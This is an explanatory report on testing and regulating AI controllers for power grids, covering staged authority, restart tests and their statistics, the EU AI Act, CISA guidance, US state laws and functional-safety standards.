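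NERC has put more emphasis on the people in the control room. Stewart and colleagues recommend its 2024 white paper on AI in grid operations. They also cite a NERC report for the warning that people often wrongly assume an AI reasons as they do. An operator who assumes this may trust a recommendation just when the program is least reliable. NERC's Level 3 alert of May 2026 dealt with data centres instead.

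The Department of Energy's draft microgrid plan describes many of the same problems as work to be done. Jhala and colleagues name five areas for development: data and computing infrastructure, secure communications, digital twins, methods for explaining and certifying AI, and training for operators. They don't rank these areas by danger. They call AI "indispensable" for coordinating networks of microgrids, including during faults and extreme weather, while the Idaho paper places autonomous control in its most dangerous category. These views are compatible, since a dangerous technology may still be worth developing, but a utility that read only the microgrid plan would learn little about where to be most careful.

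Agreement between such documents is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they draw on each other and on the same studies. For example, Stewart and colleagues cite RAND for the finding that decisions can become misaligned when some grid operators have AI and others don't. In RAND's game, the problem came from AI players with a wide choice of actions, and it got worse as their number increased. The game does not support the conclusion a utility might draw from the Idaho summary, that it would be safer if everyone adopted AI.

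### From plausible harm to probability

Expert analysis can show that a route to harm is plausible, and often how to block it, but not how frequently the harm will occur. A ranking by consequence alone can mislead a utility about where to spend its money. Suppose a wrongly timed reconnection costs 100 times as much as a missed transformer repair. If the reconnection error happens once in 1,000 years at a given site and the missed repair once a year, the missed repairs cost ten times as much in the long run. Hardly any records exist from which utilities could estimate such rates for AI controllers.

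The consultancy Gartner forecasts that a misconfigured AI system will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028 (Tarre, 2026, *Gartner warns misconfigured AI could halt G20 power*). In its example, a predictive model misclassifies a pattern of demand as instability and unnecessarily disconnects regions or a whole country. Gartner analyst Wam Voster says the cause may be "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal" rather than an attack. Gartner recommends having a secure manual override, testing every update on a digital twin, and having a way to reverse changes quickly.

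The scenario is plausible, and it resembles the false separation that Stewart and colleagues rank as most serious. It also shows a possible risk from ordinary software updates, which they mostly leave out of their list of weaknesses. But the only evidence Tarre reports is this scenario and the analyst's opinion, with no data, method or probability to support the date.

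## Rules and acceptance tests before an AI controller is connected

Testing every update on a digital twin, as Gartner advises, checks only what the twin simulates. An owner can learn more by giving a controller authority over real equipment in steps, with a question to answer before each step.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The guidance says owners should test an AI system first on purpose-built test systems, then on more realistic equipment, including hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) setups, and only then in production. The production stage can have four steps.

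### Four stages of authority

| Stage | What happens to the controller's outputs | Question to answer before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The owner records them while the existing controller runs the equipment | Are they sensible in the conditions that occur on the real network? |
| Advice only | An operator decides whether to carry out each one | Does the network respond as the designers predicted? |
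| Limited authority | They take effect automatically within a narrow range | Does the closed loop settle while neighbouring controllers are active? |
| Full authority with rollback | They take effect over the full range, and the old controller stays ready | Can the owner return to the old controller at any time without a disturbance? |

Shadow mode requires few resources and exposes problems that simulators often leave out, such as frozen sensors and late messages. But the controller's output is only recorded, so the network never responds to it. If engineers ran one of the two oscillating inverters (x = 0.3, k = 2) in shadow mode, its output would oppose every voltage error and look correct.

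Engineers can learn more by calculating the loop gain, which is the policy's slope multiplied by the network's sensitivity. They can get the slope from the recorded inputs and outputs, and here it is 2 units of reactive power per 1% change in voltage. To measure the sensitivity, they can make a small, brief change in reactive power, using a fast recorder to capture the voltage before other equipment responds. Here the voltage changes by 0.3% per unit, so the loop gain is 0.6 for one inverter. If they know that an identical inverter will share the node, they can add another 0.6, for a total of 1.2.

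A policy that acts in increments needs special treatment in shadow mode because its outputs are not applied and so cannot reduce the error. Suppose the voltage stays 1% too high because the existing controller tolerates it. If the policy adds 2 units of absorption at each step, its output will reach 20 units after ten steps. This buildup, called windup, does not show how the policy would perform in service. Engineers can prevent it by replacing the policy's record of its last output with the equipment's actual output at each step, and then judging only the next adjustment.

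In the advice stage, the network responds to the controller's recommendations, but only after a person approves each action. This works for starting a pump but is impossible for an inverter that adjusts every second. A high approval rate can mean that the advice is good or that the operators are inattentive. The owner could test the operators by inserting some deliberately bad recommendations in a training simulator and counting how many they reject. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills, and operators may need those skills for a rollback.

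An owner who limits the controller's authority during a trial should restrict its output range rather than reduce k. If each of the two inverters may use only a tenth of its capacity, 1.2 units instead of 12, the pair still oscillates. But the voltage swings by 0.72% instead of 7.2%, so engineers can detect the fault before it does much harm. If they instead cut k to a tenth, the loop gain falls to 0.12 and the voltage settles. The trial then appears successful, and the oscillation starts only when they restore k to its full value. A trial with a narrow range doesn't test large disturbances, so the owner should widen the range in several steps and include days of unusually high and low demand.

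For AI controllers with full authority, Stewart and colleagues recommend an off-switch that lets operators take over smoothly, and an automatic return to simpler control when the AI's outputs leave their expected range or its confidence is low. They report that some utilities use "watchdog" programs to monitor the quality of an AI's input data and its processing time. Such a program would not detect two healthy inverters that oscillate, because both have good data and respond on time. To detect this, it would also need to check whether the voltage keeps reversing direction.

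CISA recommends continuously refining AI models with new operating data and validating them in simulation before deployment. This is not enough for a controller, because retraining can change how strongly it responds to changes in its inputs. A retrained version should at least go back through shadow mode and limited authority.

### Restart tests

A controller can spend months in each stage without restarting, so restarts need their own tests. The numbers below are examples, and an owner would have to set the actual values for each network before testing begins.

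| Test | How to run it | Fault it can reveal | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | Leave the controller off for hours, clear its memory, and start with tanks or batteries far from their usual level | Poor decisions in states the policy never trained on | The first command is within 5% of the equipment's current output, and all values return to range within 10 minutes |
| Return after lost telemetry | Cut off the measurements for 10 minutes, then restore them; repeat with the measurements frozen | Windup, or a false jump in the measurement history | The controller hands over within 30 seconds and makes no sudden change when the data return |
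| Start while islanded | Start the controller with the microgrid disconnected from the main grid | A loop gain that is too high in the island | Each voltage swing is at most half as large as the one before |
| Two controllers restarting | Start A before B, then B before A, then both together | Interaction that depends on which one is already active | Swings shrink by at least half in all three cases |
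| Handover to the backup | Trigger it at the edge of the backup's buffer while neighbouring backups also take over | Delays that use up the buffer | The system stays within its limits and no relay trips |
| Handover from the backup | Return control as early as the rules allow | Repeated switching between the two controllers | No second handover within 30 minutes |

Tests should require swings to shrink because a voltage limit alone can miss a growing oscillation. In the two-inverter example, a deviation of 1% grows to 4.3% after eight steps and passes the 5% limit only on the ninth, so a test that ended after eight steps would record no violation.

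The number of restart orders grows quickly with the number of controllers, and five controllers can restart one after another in 120 orders. Testing each of the ten pairs in three ways takes only 30 tests, but some faults appear only with more than two controllers. With k = 1, for example, three inverters at the shared node settle, but adding a fourth destabilises them. The owner should therefore also test restarting the whole group together.

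### How many clean restarts are enough

The 3/n bound for simulated tests also applies to restarts. If each restart has a chance p of failing, the chance of n clean restarts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is about 5% when p is 3/n, so 100 clean restarts can't rule out a failure rate of 3%.

Whether 3% is acceptable depends on how often the controller restarts. If 200 sites each restart four times a year, a 3% failure rate means 24 failed restarts a year. Showing that there would be fewer than one a year across all the sites would take 2,400 restarts without a failure. At ten minutes each, these would occupy an HIL rig for 400 hours, or about 17 days. No utility would run that many on a live network. If a restart fails and engineers change the policy, they have to start the count again, because the earlier restarts tested a different controller.

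The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the restarts that will occur in service. Restarting a controller 100 times from the same state may only repeat one test 100 times. Engineers should vary the demand, the length of the outage and the order in which equipment returns.

Varying the conditions in one simulator doesn't remove the errors that all its runs share. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the real network has a connection that the simulator lacks, and that this connection would make half of all restarts fail. The simulated results would be the same either way, so even a million successful simulated restarts would leave the chance at 10%. Ten successful restarts on the real network would reduce it to about 0.01%, because a network with this fault would pass all ten only once in 1,024 attempts. Real tests are less effective at detecting faults that rarely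 cause failures. If the connection made only one restart in 100 fail, ten successful restarts would lower the chance from 10% to 9%.

A second simulator helps only if its model comes from a different source. Two programs that use the same manufacturer's inverter model can give the same wrong result, like the three calculations in the Florida power station that relied on the same voltage measurement.

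### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, these include AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

An AI controller isn't automatically a safety component. The 2024 text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as a system that monitors water pressure. A program that stops a pump at dangerous pressure would probably qualify, but one that schedules pumps to save electricity might not, even though a bad schedule could leave a town without water. A 2026 amendment narrows the definition, according to the European Parliament,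 and could exclude more controllers.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system by its intended purpose, with exemptions for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. Adding human approval doesn't change the classification, so a safety program that only advises operators could also be high-risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) also treats several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision. This might cover a demand forecast and the program that acts on it. It probably doesn't cover inverters from two makers that affect each other only through the voltage, since nobody designed them as a joint system. The guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give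 an authoritative interpretation.

Three articles of the 2024 text bear most directly on testing:

- Article 9 requires providers to manage known and reasonably foreseeable risks throughout a system's life, and to test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they define beforehand.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override its outputs and stop it in a safe state.
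- Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must be as resilient as possible to faults, including those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems.

Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after they enter service to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A utility that retrains a policy on voltages the policy helped to cause could face this problem. But two fixed policies that oscillate against each other don't learn, so only the general requirement for robustness would apply to them.

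The duties for infrastructure were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them. The new date for critical infrastructure is 2 December 2027, according to a comparison on the legal news site Mondaq. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI safety components built into products that EU sectoral safety law already covers.

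### Guidance and law in the United States

CISA's guidance addresses some of the same dangers but is voluntary. It lists "tighter coupling of actions" as a reason AI could increase the risk of cascading failures. CISA advises owners to limit how much AI controls equipment without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also advises them to define thresholds at which control returns to a conventional system. CISA says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

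The guidance recommends testing for latency and interoperability. An interoperability test normally checks whether devices can exchange data and work together as intended. Two inverters can each pass such a test with the control centre and still destabilise each other, because they affect each other through their shared voltage even without exchanging data.

Montana has a binding law, but it requires little. Digital Policy Alert's *Right to Compute Act (SB 212)* reports that the bill introduced in January 2025 required a way to shut down AI that controls critical infrastructure and return control to humans. The final version, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), instead requires a risk management policy to be written "after deploying the system". The policy must be reasonable and consider a recognised framework, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough.

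The Montana law applies to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". The law does not define that term, so it is unclear whether changing a pump's speed would count. One of the frameworks the law names is "ISO/IEC 4200", presumably a mistake for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation.

California's SB 833 would have required human oversight where state agencies use AI to operate or control access to critical infrastructure, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025). The state Senate passed the bill 37 to 0. In August 2025 the Assembly's appropriations committee postponed its hearing on the bill, and LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025) lists no later action. The legislative session ended in August 2026, so the bill has probably lapsed.

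In September 2025, Stewart and colleagues found no widespread federal regulation of AI in the electric sector and no standard way to test whether AI is safe to use on the grid. They considered existing NERC and IEEE standards poorly equipped for AI's specific risks. More recent NERC and FERC work on inverter models and computing loads may improve the models engineers use for training and testing, but it doesn't regulate AI controllers as such. CSIS has proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with the Department of Energy, FERC and industry on shared standards for validating grid AI.

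### Technical standards

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for functional safety, which covers equipment that must act correctly to prevent harm, such as an automatic shutdown. It defines four levels of reliability. For a function that seldom has to act, level 2 requires fewer than one failure in 100 demands, and level 3 fewer than one in 1,000. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 300 trials without a failure for level 2 and 3,000 for level 3. Designers therefore also rely on analysis of the equipment and a controlled development process, both of which are harder to apply to a neural network.

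ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, discusses how to use AI in or alongside safety functions. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a more detailed successor, TS 22440. CISA cautions that current international AI standards mostly suit office and business computing, and that AI may not meet the safety certifications that infrastructure requires.

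These laws and documents differ in how close they come to the two kinds of test that matter most here:

| Rule or document | Legal force | Interaction with other controllers | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding on listed safety components from December 2027 | Requires resilience to faults from interaction, but prescribes no test | Requires a safe stop, but prescribes no restart test |
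| CISA guidance | Voluntary | Recommends interoperability tests | Recommends plans to bypass or replace the AI, but no restart test |
| Montana law | Binding | No test | No test |
| IEC 61508 | Depends on national law or contract | The specification must cover connections to other systems | The specification must cover start-up and shutdown |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance | No requirement | No requirement |
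| IEEE 1547 | Depends on adoption by states and utilities | Certification tests mainly cover one device at a time | Limits when and how a generator may return |

IEC 61508 comes closest to requiring restart tests, but only for safety functions. An owner who puts the safety function in a separate relay can treat the AI controller as ordinary equipment. This is good engineering, because the relay works whatever the AI does, but it leaves the AI's restart outside the standard's strictest requirements.

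### Whether existing equipment rules are enough

One argument against special rules for AI is that equipment rules already apply regardless of the software used. The reconnection limits in IEEE 1547 and the relay that guards an open switch work the same way whether the command came from a neural network or a person. The disturbances in Germany, Florida and Virginia came from conventional automation, so a law limited to AI would have prevented none of them. Such a law might also encourage makers to avoid it by not calling their products AI.

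The opposing argument is that equipment tests rely on control rules that are fixed and easy to describe. An ordinary volt-var curve consists of a few straight segments, so testing the points where they meet reveals most of its shape. A neural policy's output can change sharply between any two test points, and retraining can change the policy overnight without changing the hardware. The same disturbances are also evidence against the existing rules, because the equipment involved worked as designed and still interacted badly. ERCOT, for example, had no rule on how long solar plants should wait before restarting.

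The case for testing interaction and restarts is therefore strong for any fast automatic controller, learned or not, that is large enough to affect its neighbours. AI controllers also need a rule that every retrained version counts as a new controller and must pass the tests again. Owners needn't do all of this testing themselves. A maker could run the thousands of restarts once for each version on a hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) rig and publish the largest change in the policy's output per unit change in its input. A utility would then only have to test how that version behaves with the other controllers on its own network.
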